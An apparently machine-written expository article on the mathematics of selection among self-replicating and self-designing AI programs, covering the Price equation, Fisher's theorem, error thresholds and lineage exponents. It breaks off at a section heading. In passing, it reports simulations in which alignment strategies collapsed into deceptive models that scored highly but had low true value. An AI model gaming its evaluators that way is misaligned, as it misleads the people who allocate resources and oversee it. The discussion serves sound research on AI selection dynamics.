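# Selection among self-replicating AI programs: when it leads to high fitness and when it does not

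## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Selection among self-replicating programs is a form of evolution. Some programs copy themselves, others write the programs that will replace them, and those that leave more successors come to make up a larger share of the running programs. It resembles natural selection among organisms, and much of the mathematics comes from biology. An important difference is that genes mostly change through small copying errors, whereas a program that designs its successor can change almost everything in a single generation.

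The question is what eventually happens to a population of self-replicating programs when they receive computing resources according to some score. Under some conditions, high-scoring programs provably fill the machine. Under others, the average score falls, goes up and down forever, or becomes enormous while most of the programs running at that moment score zero.

### What makes programs evolve

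Biologists usually start from three conditions for evolution by natural selection that Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) drew from Darwin's argument. Individuals in a population differ. Their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, then proposes two reformulations.

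The conditions do not mention genes. Lewontin pointed out that they require only a correlation between parent and offspring, whatever mechanism produces it, and therefore apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences. Some of the examples in the paper are single molecules. Spiegelman and colleagues had put RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw materials, and mistakes in copying produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The variant has a large advantage in one tube and none in the other, so the fitness of a molecule or a program depends on its environment. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if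 one divides faster.

A program can literally meet these conditions by copying its own instructions into free memory. If an instruction changes during copying, the copy differs from its parent and passes the change on. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could carry a blueprint of itself and build offspring from it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes the effects of random errors in that blueprint. An error in the parts that do the copying results in a machine that cannot reproduce, but if the error is in an extra part that does something else, the machine can still reproduce and its descendants inherit the change.

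Present-day AI models reproduce in a looser sense. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes lineages of models that vary through training, compete for computing power, capital and attention, and replicate when companies deploy them or distil them (train a new model on the outputs of an old one). Models whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, whether or not they intend to reproduce.

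Lewontin concludes only that the population will undergo evolutionary change while the three conditions hold. Showing that the change raises fitness, let alone maximizes it, takes further assumptions.

### Fitness, population share and mean fitness

A program's fitness is the number of offspring it receives per generation, or its share of the resources for offspring. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) takes fitness to be the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants.

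Fitness means reproductive success and does not imply that a program is good. A program may have high fitness because it does useful work, because it is short and quick to copy, or because its answers impress whoever allocates the computers. Selection favors it in each case. In the simulations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most of the alignment strategies collapsed into deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value.

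The population share of a type of program, or of a line of descent, is the fraction of running programs that belong to it. Mean fitness, written ⟨f(t)⟩, is the average fitness of all the programs running in generation t: multiply each type's share by its fitness and add up the results. If every program copies itself exactly, one rule gives the shares in the next generation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

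A type gains share when its fitness is above the mean fitness and loses share when it is below. Dividing by the mean fitness keeps the shares adding up to one.

Take 100 programs, of which 50 are slow copiers with fitness 1 and 50 are fast copiers with fitness 2. The mean is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. The slow programs leave 50 copies and the fast ones leave 100, so in the next generation a third of the 150 programs are slow and two thirds are fast. The mean is now 1.67. Continuing in the same way gives:

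| Generation | Share with fitness 1 | Share with fitness 2 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1024/1025 | 1.999 |

There are still 50 slow programs after ten generations, but their share has collapsed because the fast ones have doubled ten times. If both fitness values were ten times as large, the shares in the table would be the same, since only the ratio between them matters.

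All of this depends on exact copying. Suppose every slow program writes a fast successor and every fast program writes a slow one. The 50 slow programs leave 50 fast ones, the 50 fast programs leave 100 slow ones, and the mean drops from 1.5 to 1.33. A generation later it is back at 1.5, and the cycle repeats. The programs still vary, and some still leave more offspring than others, but fit parents have unfit children. Nobody would build such a system on purpose, but programs that design their successors could behave in a similar way, so results about exact copying do not automatically apply to them.

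The example also holds the fitness of each type fixed. But a program's fitness can depend on which other programs are in the population. For example, a program that lives off others does well only while those others are present. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, and Lewontin thought such selection was common and perhaps even the rule.

### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that selection leads to high fitness requires a standard for what counts as high. A program is reachable if the starting program's line of descent can eventually produce it. The best reachable fitness, f*, is the smallest number that no reachable program's fitness exceeds (the least upper bound). There may be no program that attains it. For example, if the reachable fitness values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, f* is 1 although every program falls short of 1. If no such number exists, f* is infinite and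 fitness is unbounded.

"Selection leads to high fitness" can then make at least four different claims:

1. Mean fitness rises in every generation, or at least never falls.
2. The long-run geometric average of mean fitness stays above some floor.
3. Mean fitness converges to f*.
4. The whole population concentrates near f*: for any margin one cares to choose, the share of programs whose fitness is within that margin of f* approaches 100%.

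The table shows mean fitness rising. For programs of fixed fitness that copy themselves exactly, this rise is a theorem, due to the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. We can infer little from it about how high the population's fitness gets, because the mean can rise in every generation by smaller and smaller steps and level off far below f*.

The floor applies to a geometric average because populations grow by multiplication. A population with mean fitness 4 in one generation and 1 in the next ends up four times as large, as does a population with mean fitness 2 in both. The geometric average is 2 for both populations, since √(4 × 1) = 2, while the ordinary average is 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second. In the example where fast and slow programs produce each other, the mean never settles, but its geometric average settles at √2, about 1.41. A floor of this kind therefore rules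 out a lasting decline but allows any number of bad generations, provided that good ones make up for them.

A population can have a high mean fitness even when most of its programs are unfit. Suppose 90 out of 100 programs have fitness 0 and the other ten have fitness 1,000. The mean is 100. If every program had fitness 50 instead, the mean would be half as high, but no program would have fitness 0.

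With exact copying, the 90 failures leave no offspring and are gone after one generation. But suppose the ten successful programs are unreliable designers, and only one in ten of their successors is as good as its parent while the rest are worthless. The ten leave 10,000 offspring between them, of which 1,000 have fitness 1,000 and 9,000 have fitness 0. The proportions are unchanged, so in every generation nine programs out of ten score zero and mean fitness stays at 100, while f* is 1,000. This population has a respectable floor, but its mean does not rise or converge to f*, and the population does not come close to concentrating there.

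The figure of 100 equals the lower bound that a theorem of Harris gives for this case. If every program has probability at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, and f* is finite, then the long-run geometric average is at least η × f*, here 0.1 × 1,000. The example shows that these conditions alone cannot guarantee a higher average.

When f* is finite, convergence of the mean to f* implies concentration. No program can score above f* to offset the low scorers, so when the mean is close to f*, very few programs can be far below it. For example, if f* is 1,000 and the mean is 990, at most 1% of programs can be at zero. Harris proves both convergence and concentration for this case, assuming that every program has some minimum chance of founding a locked line, which is a line of exact copies that never changes again. When f* is infinite, a rising mean no longer implies concentration,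 because a minority of programs with enormous fitness can raise the mean without limit while a large part of the population has zero fitness.

### Where the evidence comes from

A proof applies to actual programs only if they satisfy its assumptions, and we need observations to check whether they do. These observations come from three rather different settings.

Digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional errors. A program's fitness can be just the number of copies it makes, so nobody has to score it. This makes experiments with digital organisms the closest to biology.

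In evolutionary search, people run a loop that generates variants of a program, tests them, keeps the promising ones and starts again from those. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives three recent examples. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, an AI system proposes changes to programs, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code. The experimenters choose how to score the programs, so fitness means whatever they decide to measure.

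The AI developer Anthropic reports, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their next versions. In Harris's model of this setting, people allocate the computing resources and the programs determine what their descendants look like. In the real setting, nobody can rerun history many times to see how often it turns out the same way.

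These cases differ in who controls reproduction, and some of the current dispute is about that difference. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry regards present methods as domestication, since people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. That seems right as far as it goes, and it is another reason to examine the whole population instead of its average.

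The question matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made prominent the argument that the most successful AI agents will likely have undesirable traits, and the strength of that argument depends partly on how thoroughly selection fills a population with its fittest members. If the population concentrates near f*, its behavior depends almost entirely on what the people allocating resources reward. If it does not, a population with a good average score may still contain many systems that behave quite differently.

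## Proofs for fixed programs and for random copying errors

When programs copy themselves exactly and each type has a fixed fitness, selection fills the machine with the fittest type present at the start. The proof takes a few lines and uses an equation that also holds when programs make copying errors, so the same equation can show where those errors undo the fitness gains from selection.

### The Price equation

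George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. Harris derives it for discrete generations as follows. Let xₙ be the population share of type n, fₙ its fitness, and zₙ any numerical property of the type, such as the length of its code. The average of z over the population is z̄ = Σ xₙzₙ.

Selection changes the share of type n from xₙ to xₙfₙ/⟨f⟩, which is the rule for exact copying from the previous section. Then the offspring appear, and they may differ from their parents. Let z′ₙ be the average of z among the offspring of type n. The population average in the next generation is Σ (xₙfₙ/⟨f⟩) z′ₙ. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

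change in z̄ = Σ (xₙfₙ/⟨f⟩ − xₙ) zₙ + Σ (xₙfₙ/⟨f⟩)(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The sum on the left, the selection term, is the covariance between z and relative fitness f/⟨f⟩. It is positive if programs with high z leave more offspring than average. The sum on the right, the transmission term, is the average difference in z between offspring and parent, weighted toward parents with more offspring.

The derivation is only bookkeeping, so the equation holds for any population, whatever its programs do. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that Nowak and Highfield criticize this universal applicability as a mere tautology, while the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank regards it as a strength. Both have a point. We can't use the equation to predict whether fitness rises without knowing the difference between offspring and parents, but it does show that this difference is the only extra information needed.

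### Fisher's theorem

Now let z be fitness itself. The covariance of f/⟨f⟩ with f is the variance of f divided by its mean, so

⟨f(t+1)⟩ − ⟨f(t)⟩ = Var(f)/⟨f(t)⟩ + transmission term

In the simplest form of Fisher's theorem, copying is exact and fitness is fixed, so offspring have the same fitness as their parents and the transmission term is zero. The change in mean fitness then comes only from the variance in fitness, which is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising only when all running programs have equal fitness.

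In the earlier example of slow and fast copiers, the initial variance is 0.25, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.25/1.5 = 0.17, which matches the first step in the table.

The full equation also accounts for the examples in which fit parents had unfit children. When slow programs write fast ones and fast programs write slow ones, the selection term is still +0.17. But a third of the offspring are now fitter than their parents by 1 and two thirds are less fit by 1, so the transmission term is −0.33 and mean fitness falls. In the population where one successor in ten has fitness 1,000 and the rest have fitness 0, selection adds 900 to the mean in every generation and the bad design of most successors subtracts 900.

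Under exact copying, each generation multiplies the ratio between the numbers of two types by the ratio of their fitness values. The fittest type present at the start therefore approaches 100% of the population, and mean fitness converges to the fitness of that type. Since exact copying produces no new programs, the best initial program is also the best reachable one, and all four claims from the previous section hold. However, mean fitness stays low if every initial program has low fitness.

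Much of the literature uses continuous time, where a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness (replicator dynamics). Mean fitness then rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) derive both results in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*. They add that Fisher never stated the theorem in rigorous mathematical form, and that mean fitness generally does not rise steadily in more complex systems.

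### When fitness depends on the other programs

Selection can lower mean fitness when fitness is frequency-dependent. Suppose programs meet in random pairs and a program's fitness is its average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

If 90% of the programs cooperate at the start, a cooperator's fitness is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, a defector's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. Defectors leave more offspring, so their share grows. But each defector that replaces a cooperator lowers the fitness of all the other programs, and after one generation the mean is 2.82. After five generations, fewer than a third of the programs cooperate and the mean is 1.84. After ten, practically every program is a defector with fitness 1.

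All the programs in this example copy themselves perfectly. In the first generation, the selection term is +0.11, as Fisher's theorem requires. The transmission term is −0.19 because an exact copy of a program meets more defectors than its parent did, which lowers its fitness. Biologists have long known about this problem. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review of mathematical models of evolution, states that populations under frequency-dependent selection do not generally evolve toward a fitness maximum.

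Mean fitness can also rise and still end up far below the highest level possible. Suppose each program does well only among its own kind. A program of type A gets a payoff of 3 when it meets another A, a program of type B gets 1 when it meets another B, and mixed pairs get nothing. If 20% of the population is A and the rest is B, then A has fitness 0.6 and B has fitness 0.8. B spreads because its larger starting share outweighs A's higher payoff, and the mean climbs from 0.76 to 1. In a population of only A, the mean would be 3. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina call this kind of system autocatalytic replication, and prove that the mean never falls and that the type with the largest product of payoff and starting share wins.

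Another of their systems is the hypercycle, a closed loop in which each type can reproduce only with the help of the previous one. No member of the loop dies out, and the population has no fittest type. With up to four members, their shares of the population settle at an equilibrium, but with five or more that equilibrium is unstable.

Is there a condition under which frequency dependence does no harm? Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, proposes one for AI systems that decide how many copies of themselves to run. In continuous time,

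rate of change of mean fitness = Var(f) + E

where E is the feedback, meaning the change in the mean that occurs because programs' fitness shifts as the population shifts. Vallier assumes that the size of E is at most γ × Var(f), for some γ below 1, throughout a region that the population never leaves. The mean then rises at a rate of at least (1 − γ) × Var(f), and it keeps rising until all the programs present are equally fit.

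This condition assumes nearly everything one would like to prove. The mean changes at the rate Var(f) + E by definition, so requiring E to stay above −Var(f) is the same as requiring the mean to rise. Checking the condition for actual programs would require knowing how each program's fitness responds to every mix of the others that can occur. The condition also fails in familiar games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the feedback is negative and between 1.5 and 4 times as large as the variance, whatever the share of cooperators. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, one program's gain is always another's loss. The mean therefore stays at zero, the feedback exactly cancels the variance, and the shares of the three types cycle forever.

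The condition is also stricter than necessary. In a game like Vallier's example of A and B, the feedback equals the variance, so no γ below 1 satisfies it. Yet the mean rises at twice the rate that Fisher's theorem gives, because the feedback is positive. Only negative feedback can stop the mean from rising, and Vallier's proof uses only the lower limit on E.

Vallier tries to derive the condition from the payoffs. He defines swirl as a measure of how lopsided the payoffs between pairs of programs are, and argues that the feedback is at most a constant times the swirl times the variance. This bound is wrong as stated, because A and B always get the same payoff as their partner, so the swirl is zero but the feedback is not. Lopsided payoffs may still be the cause of the trouble, but the bound must be fixed before anyone can rely on it.

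### When conditions change

Fitness can also change for reasons outside the population, such as when people change the test that determines which programs get computing time. For example, a volatile type might alternate between leaving 3 offspring per program in one generation and 0.3 in the next, while a steady type always leaves 1.1. The volatile type has the higher average, 1.65, but over two generations it multiplies by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, while the steady type multiplies by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After 20 generations, 1,000 volatile programs would shrink to about 350, and 1,000 steady ones would grow to about 6,700.

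Within each generation, selection acts as Fisher's theorem describes. If the two types start with equal numbers in a good generation, mean fitness is 2.05 and the volatile type's share rises to 73%. Then conditions turn bad, and mean fitness falls to 0.51 in a population where selection has just made the less suited type more common. In the long run the steady type takes over, and mean fitness settles at 1.1.

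The geometric average of growth decides the contest, and it is √0.9 = 0.95 for the volatile type against 1.1 for its competitor. This holds even if conditions do not alternate regularly. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) treats the logarithm of population size as a random walk whose drift is the average logarithm of fitness, and if the drift is not positive, the population is sure to die out eventually. If good and bad generations come at random with equal probability, the volatile type has a drift of −0.05 per generation, so it is sure to die out. Its expected number still grows by 65% per generation because a few very lucky histories raise the average.

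The volatile type's growth depends heavily on whether its programs all have good and bad generations together. If half of them leave 3 offspring and the other half leave 0.3 in every generation, the type grows by a factor of 1.65 each generation and easily beats the steady one. Luck that affects programs separately averages out within a generation, so the ordinary average gives the growth rate. The geometric average applies when the same luck affects the whole line at once.

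A common shortcut estimates the geometric average by dividing the variance by twice the mean and subtracting the result from the mean. It works only when the variance is small compared with the mean. In an example from Frank's *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011), the shortcut gives 1.75 for 3 and 1, close to the true value of 1.73. For 3 and 0.3 it gives 1.10, which would make the contest look like a tie. Frank also warns that the geometric average alone often misleads, because it hides the details that decide evolutionary success. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) points out one such detail, which is that the criterion assumes an infinite time horizon, while actual contests end. If the experiment stops after a good generation, the volatile type may well be ahead.

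A line of descent can protect itself by spreading its bets across different behaviors, even if this lowers its ordinary average number of offspring. In a simple model used by Lo and Zhao, only one of two behaviors, a or b, succeeds in each generation, and programs that chose the other leave no offspring. If a succeeds with probability p, a line that always chooses a has the highest expected number of offspring in the next generation whenever p is above one half, but it dies out the first time a fails. A line's long-run growth is highest when a fraction p of its members choose a and the rest choose b. The answer is less clear in larger and more realistic settings, and *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) describes it as an open question which of the many possible ways of spreading bets natural selection favors.

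### How long a rare type takes to spread

Even when selection is certain to get there, it may need a long time. Lo and Zhao let the success probability in their model change once and for all, and start with a small share q₀ of programs that already suit the new conditions. Let Δ be the advantage of those programs in expected logarithmic growth per generation. As q₀ becomes small, the expected time that the population needs to adapt grows like

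log(1/q₀)/Δ

They call this delay the seed penalty. The formula holds because the ratio of adapted to unadapted programs grows by a factor of about e^Δ per generation, and it has to grow by a factor of about 1/q₀ before the two groups are equal in size.

For a type with 10% more offspring than the rest, Δ is log 1.1 = 0.095. If it starts as one program in a million, it needs 13.8/0.095, or about 145 generations, to make up half the population. Halfway through that time it is still only one program in a thousand, and the mean fitness of the population has hardly changed. After it reaches half, it needs another 48 generations to reach 99%. Starting at one in a billion lengthens the wait for half the population only to 217 generations, whereas cutting the advantage to 1% lengthens it to nearly 1,400 generations, even from one in a million.

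Lo and Zhao compare this with two faster processes. In the first, which they call Lamarckian, unadapted programs also learn and pass on what they have learned, so each generation closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior. In the second, agent-directed evolution, programs first generate several variants of themselves, each closing a random part of the gap, and an evaluator keeps the best one for further learning.

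Their measure of success is growth regret, the logarithmic growth that a population loses by not behaving in the best possible way. In their simulations, the success probability of behavior a changes from 0.4 to 0.6, one program in 10,000 is already adapted, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation. The expected times to reduce growth regret are:

| Remaining growth regret | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
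|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

(The 145 in the table has nothing to do with the 145 generations above, which come from a different advantage and a different starting share.)

Under selection alone, most of the time passes before the rare type becomes common. Learning removes that wait because the unadapted programs improve instead of being replaced. In the long run, growth regret shrinks at a rate of 2Δ under selection alone and −2 log(1 − λ) with learning, so learning is faster whenever λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.08 here. Search always adds a further gain. With n variants, this gain grows roughly like the logarithm of n if a single variant can close almost the whole gap, but it is bounded if a variant can close at most part of the gap.

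The size of these differences depends on the generous assumption that every act of learning and every variant moves behavior in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain. Real self-modifying programs can also make themselves worse, and Lo and Zhao prove separately that search converges just as quickly on the wrong behavior when the evaluator has the wrong target. Their model of selection alone has the opposite limitation because it contains no mutation, so a population that starts with no adapted programs never gains any.

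### Copying errors and the error threshold

Copying errors can supply new types, but they also damage the good ones. The standard model of this goes back to the chemist Manfred Eigen, who introduced it in 1971 to study the first self-replicating molecules. Let Qᵢⱼ be the probability that an offspring of type j is of type i. Then

number of type i in the next generation = Σ Qᵢⱼ × fⱼ × number of type j

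with the sum running over all types j. Each generation multiplies the list of numbers by the same matrix, and a classical result about such matrices, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, settles what happens in the long run. If there are finitely many types and errors can eventually lead from any type to any other, then, under a mild technical condition, the shares converge to one particular mix, whatever the starting point. Mean fitness converges to the growth factor of that mix. Eigen called the mix a quasispecies. It is a cloud of related types that keep producing one another, and selection favors the cloud that grows fastest as a whole, which need not contain only fit programs.

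Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) explain in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* that as a population approaches equilibrium, its mean fitness may rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction. If the population starts with only copies of the best program, its mean fitness can only fall.

In the simplest case, the best program has fitness a and all others have fitness 1. If the best program has N instructions and each is miscopied with probability q, the chance of an error-free copy is (1 − q)^N. Other programs mutate into the best one so rarely that we can ignore it. When the best program is rare, the mean fitness is about 1, so each instance of it leaves about a × (1 − q)^N perfect copies per generation. It can persist only if this number is greater than 1. The error threshold is the error rate at which the number equals 1.

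With 100 instructions and a 1% error rate, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.99^100 = 0.37. The best program therefore needs 1/0.37, or about 2.7 times the fitness of the others, merely to avoid disappearing. A program with twice the fitness of its competitors is lost. Above the threshold it survives, but the population does not fill up with it:

| Fitness of the best program | Its final share | Final mean fitness |
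|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 36% | 37 |

The best program's share of the population never exceeds 37%, however large its advantage, because only 37% of its offspring are perfect copies. If the best program survives, mean fitness is always 37% of f*. This is the floor of η × f* from the previous section, where η is the chance of a perfect copy.

The threshold also limits how long a program can be. At a 1% error rate, a program with a tenfold advantage can be sustained up to a length of about 229 instructions, and halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov stress that this rule holds only when one program is fitter than the rest and all the others are equally fit. With other distributions of fitness, the threshold can depend on length differently, and in some cases there is no sharp threshold.

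How a program's score determines its number of offspring also matters. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (Musso and Feverati, 2011) studies small abstract computers that evolve through tournaments between two programs. The one with the better score leaves two copies, and the other leaves none. A program's fitness therefore cannot exceed 2, whatever its score, so the best programs survive only if more than half of their copies are free of harmful errors. At a 1% error rate, they can have at most 68 instructions in which an error does harm. A program with 100 such instructions is lost even if it scores a thousand times better than its rivals. In the paper's simulations, the amount of code that programs executed seldom exceeded the calculated limit.

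These calculations assume a very large population. In a finite population, the best type will eventually die out by chance if nothing can mutate back into it. But this takes several orders of magnitude longer on average below the error threshold than above it, so the threshold is still a good guide in practice.

### Survival of the flattest

If errors are frequent, a program benefits from having offspring that still work despite them. Suppose types are points in a d-dimensional space, and an error moves an offspring a random distance from its parent. Most offspring of a program on a tall, narrow fitness peak are less fit than their parent, while offspring of a program on a low, broad hill are about as fit as theirs. When programs on the broad hill outcompete those on the peak, biologists call it survival of the flattest.

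Harris calculates the long-run growth factor for peaks shaped like a bell curve. Let f_max be the height of the peak and ν the variance of the errors divided by the squared width of the peak. Then

growth factor = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

To prove this, Harris starts with a bell-shaped cloud of programs around the top. Selection narrows the cloud because programs near the top leave more offspring, while copying errors widen it. The two effects balance at exactly one width, and the formula gives the cloud's mean fitness at that width.

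In two dimensions, the exponent is 1. For a peak of height 2 with ν = 1, the fraction in brackets is 0.38 and the growth factor is 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide has ν = 0.01, a fraction of 0.90 and a growth factor of 0.90. If the two peaks are too far apart for copying errors to lead from one to the other, the number of programs on the low peak grows by about 18% per generation relative to the number on the high peak, and the low peak's programs take over. Mean fitness ends at 0.90, although programs with fitness 2 are possible and may have been present at the start.

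Making the variance of the errors a hundred times smaller reverses the result. The tall, narrow peak then grows at 1.81 and the broad one at 0.99, so the narrow peak wins, as it would under Fisher's theorem. Adding dimensions favors the broad peak, because errors can then lower fitness in more directions. To win, the narrow peak would have to be 2.4 times as high as the broad one in two dimensions and about 75 times as high in ten.

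Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* that the error threshold, often described as the point at which mutation overwhelms selection, is survival of the flattest on a smaller scale. The best program is a narrow fitness peak, and its many inferior mutants form a plain. Beyond the threshold, selection favors the mutants because they have the higher growth factor as a group, since their offspring are other mutants that are no worse. The population then spreads evenly over all the mutants, but only because the model makes them equally fit and equally robust. When Tejero and colleagues made some mutants less prone to errors than others, the population moved toward the more robust ones. Their calculation supports the view that selection continues beyond the threshold but no longer favors the program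 with the highest fitness.

Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirm survival of the flattest, and researchers have also tested the prediction on digital organisms. It is less certain that the prediction applies to programs that design their successors, because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction, which Harris considers reasonable for DNA but not for deliberate design. Convergence to a fixed mix also requires that there be finitely many types and that errors can lead from any type to any other. A line of programs that keeps producing new designs and never returns to an old one meets neither requirement, so its population shares may never settle.

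## Proofs for programs that design their successors

Harris models programs that keep writing new programs and never return to an old one. The model keeps Eigen's equation, but programs design their successors instead of copying themselves with errors. The population has no fixed mix of programs to settle into, and its fitness can even decline to zero. Selection favors programs whose descendants do well over many generations, which may not be the ones with the highest fitness now.

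### A tree of possible programs

One terabyte of memory can hold about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs. Nearly all of them would crash or get stuck in a loop, and only a tiny fraction could design a working successor. Harris expects that this fraction still contains a large number of programs. If successors keep getting more complex, a line of descent almost never produces the same program twice.

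For this reason, Harris arranges the programs in a tree. The starting program is the root, its branches lead to the programs it might write, their branches lead to the programs those might write, and so on without end. Two sets of numbers describe the tree:

- The design probability Qₙₘ is the probability that program m writes program n as its successor, given that it writes any successor at all. For each m, these probabilities add up to one.
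- The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to the descendants of m. A program that often crashes or runs out of time before it finishes a successor has lower fitness, and one that never finishes has fitness zero.

Every program except the root has exactly one possible parent. If m is the parent of n, then

number of n in generation t + 1 = Qₙₘ × fₘ × number of m in generation t

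For example, if a program has fitness 4 and writes A three times out of four and B otherwise, it leaves an average of three copies of A and one of B. These averages can be fractions.

The tree never leads back to an earlier program, but programs can still copy themselves, because an exact copy counts as a new program with its parent's code. Each program on the tree therefore belongs to a single generation. If people change the test between generations, the model allows a copy to have a different fitness from its parent.

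Harris assumes that people control f but not Q. A program's code and the computer determine what it writes, but people decide which of the resulting programs run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division of labor at AI companies. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The division is not complete, since anyone who sets priorities also influences what the systems design. The proofs still hold as long as each program's design probabilities are fixed.

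Earlier theories of evolving programs mostly relied on random change. In *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, Chaitin (2010) calculated how fast a single program's fitness rises through random mutations. Lo and Zhao trace the idea that design might take over from random variation to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected this to make evolution far faster. Harris does not assume that design leads to improvement, so a program may write successors that are better, worse or useless.

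### Growth, and how fitness can fall to zero

Let N(t) be the number of programs in generation t. Each program m leaves fₘ offspring, whatever it designs, because its design probabilities add up to one. Adding up the offspring of all the programs gives

N(t+1) = Σ fₘ × number of m = ⟨f(t)⟩ × N(t)

The population therefore grows each generation by a factor equal to its mean fitness. If it starts from one program, N(t) is the product of the mean fitnesses of all generations before t, and the t-th root of N(t) is their geometric average. We can thus find the long-run average of mean fitness by counting programs.

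The same identity holds for all the descendants of any one program, but not for programs that merely share a trait, such as being deceptive, because programs without the trait may write programs that have it.

Nothing so far prevents fitness from falling. Suppose the starting program has fitness 1 and always writes the same successor, with fitness 1/2, which always writes one with fitness 1/3, and so on. Mean fitness falls toward zero, and selection cannot prevent this because every generation contains only one type of program.

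Variation among successors is not enough to raise mean fitness. Suppose that half of every program's successors have 90% of its fitness and the other half have 50%. Selection favors the better designs, which adds 0.06 to mean fitness between the first and second generations after the root. But the transmission term subtracts 0.23 because all successors are worse than their parents, so mean fitness falls from 0.70 to 0.53. No program in generation t can have fitness above 0.9^t, so after 50 generations the mean is at most about 0.005.

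In a real laboratory, people would notice the decline and go back to an earlier version. Many systems for automated improvement store old candidates for this purpose, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement. But these safeguards are additional assumptions, and Harris shows what some of them achieve.

### The lineage exponent

Suppose one program has fitness 10 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while a second program and all its descendants have fitness 2.

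| Generation | Programs in the first line | Programs in the second line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

The first program is five times as fit as the second, but its line falls behind after four generations and its share of the population goes to zero. We need each line's long-run growth factor to predict which one wins.

Let Sₙ(t) be the number of descendants that one program n has after t generations. Its lineage exponent is

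gₙ = limit of Sₙ(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

By the growth identity, this equals the long-run geometric average of mean fitness among n's descendants. It is 1 for the first program in the table and 2 for the second.

A program can do well at its tasks and still design poor successors, because designing successors is a separate skill. *What Improves, Who Drives It* makes a similar distinction between inheriting better performance and inheriting a better way of improving. One of its examples is AIDE², a research agent whose code accumulated improvements while the outer procedure that produced them stayed fixed during the main run. The agent's rising scores therefore do not show that the procedure was getting better.

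**A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's.** Suppose that program n leads to program m after k generations, and that each n leaves c copies of m by then, where c may be tiny but is not zero. The descendants of those copies are also descendants of n, so

Sₙ(t+k) ≥ c × Sₘ(t)

As we take higher roots, c matters less. If c is one in a million, its tenth root is 0.25, but its thousandth root is 0.986, and higher roots approach 1. The delay of k generations also stops mattering. The line of n therefore grows at least as fast as the line of m in the long run, which means gₙ ≥ gₘ.

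Fitness can rise from parent to child, but the exponent cannot, because the parent's exponent already accounts for every improvement its descendants could make. If a program can write only finitely many different successors, and all their exponents exist, at least one successor has the same exponent as its parent, since the sum of finitely many lineages grows as fast as the fastest of them.

### Takeover, extinction and comebacks

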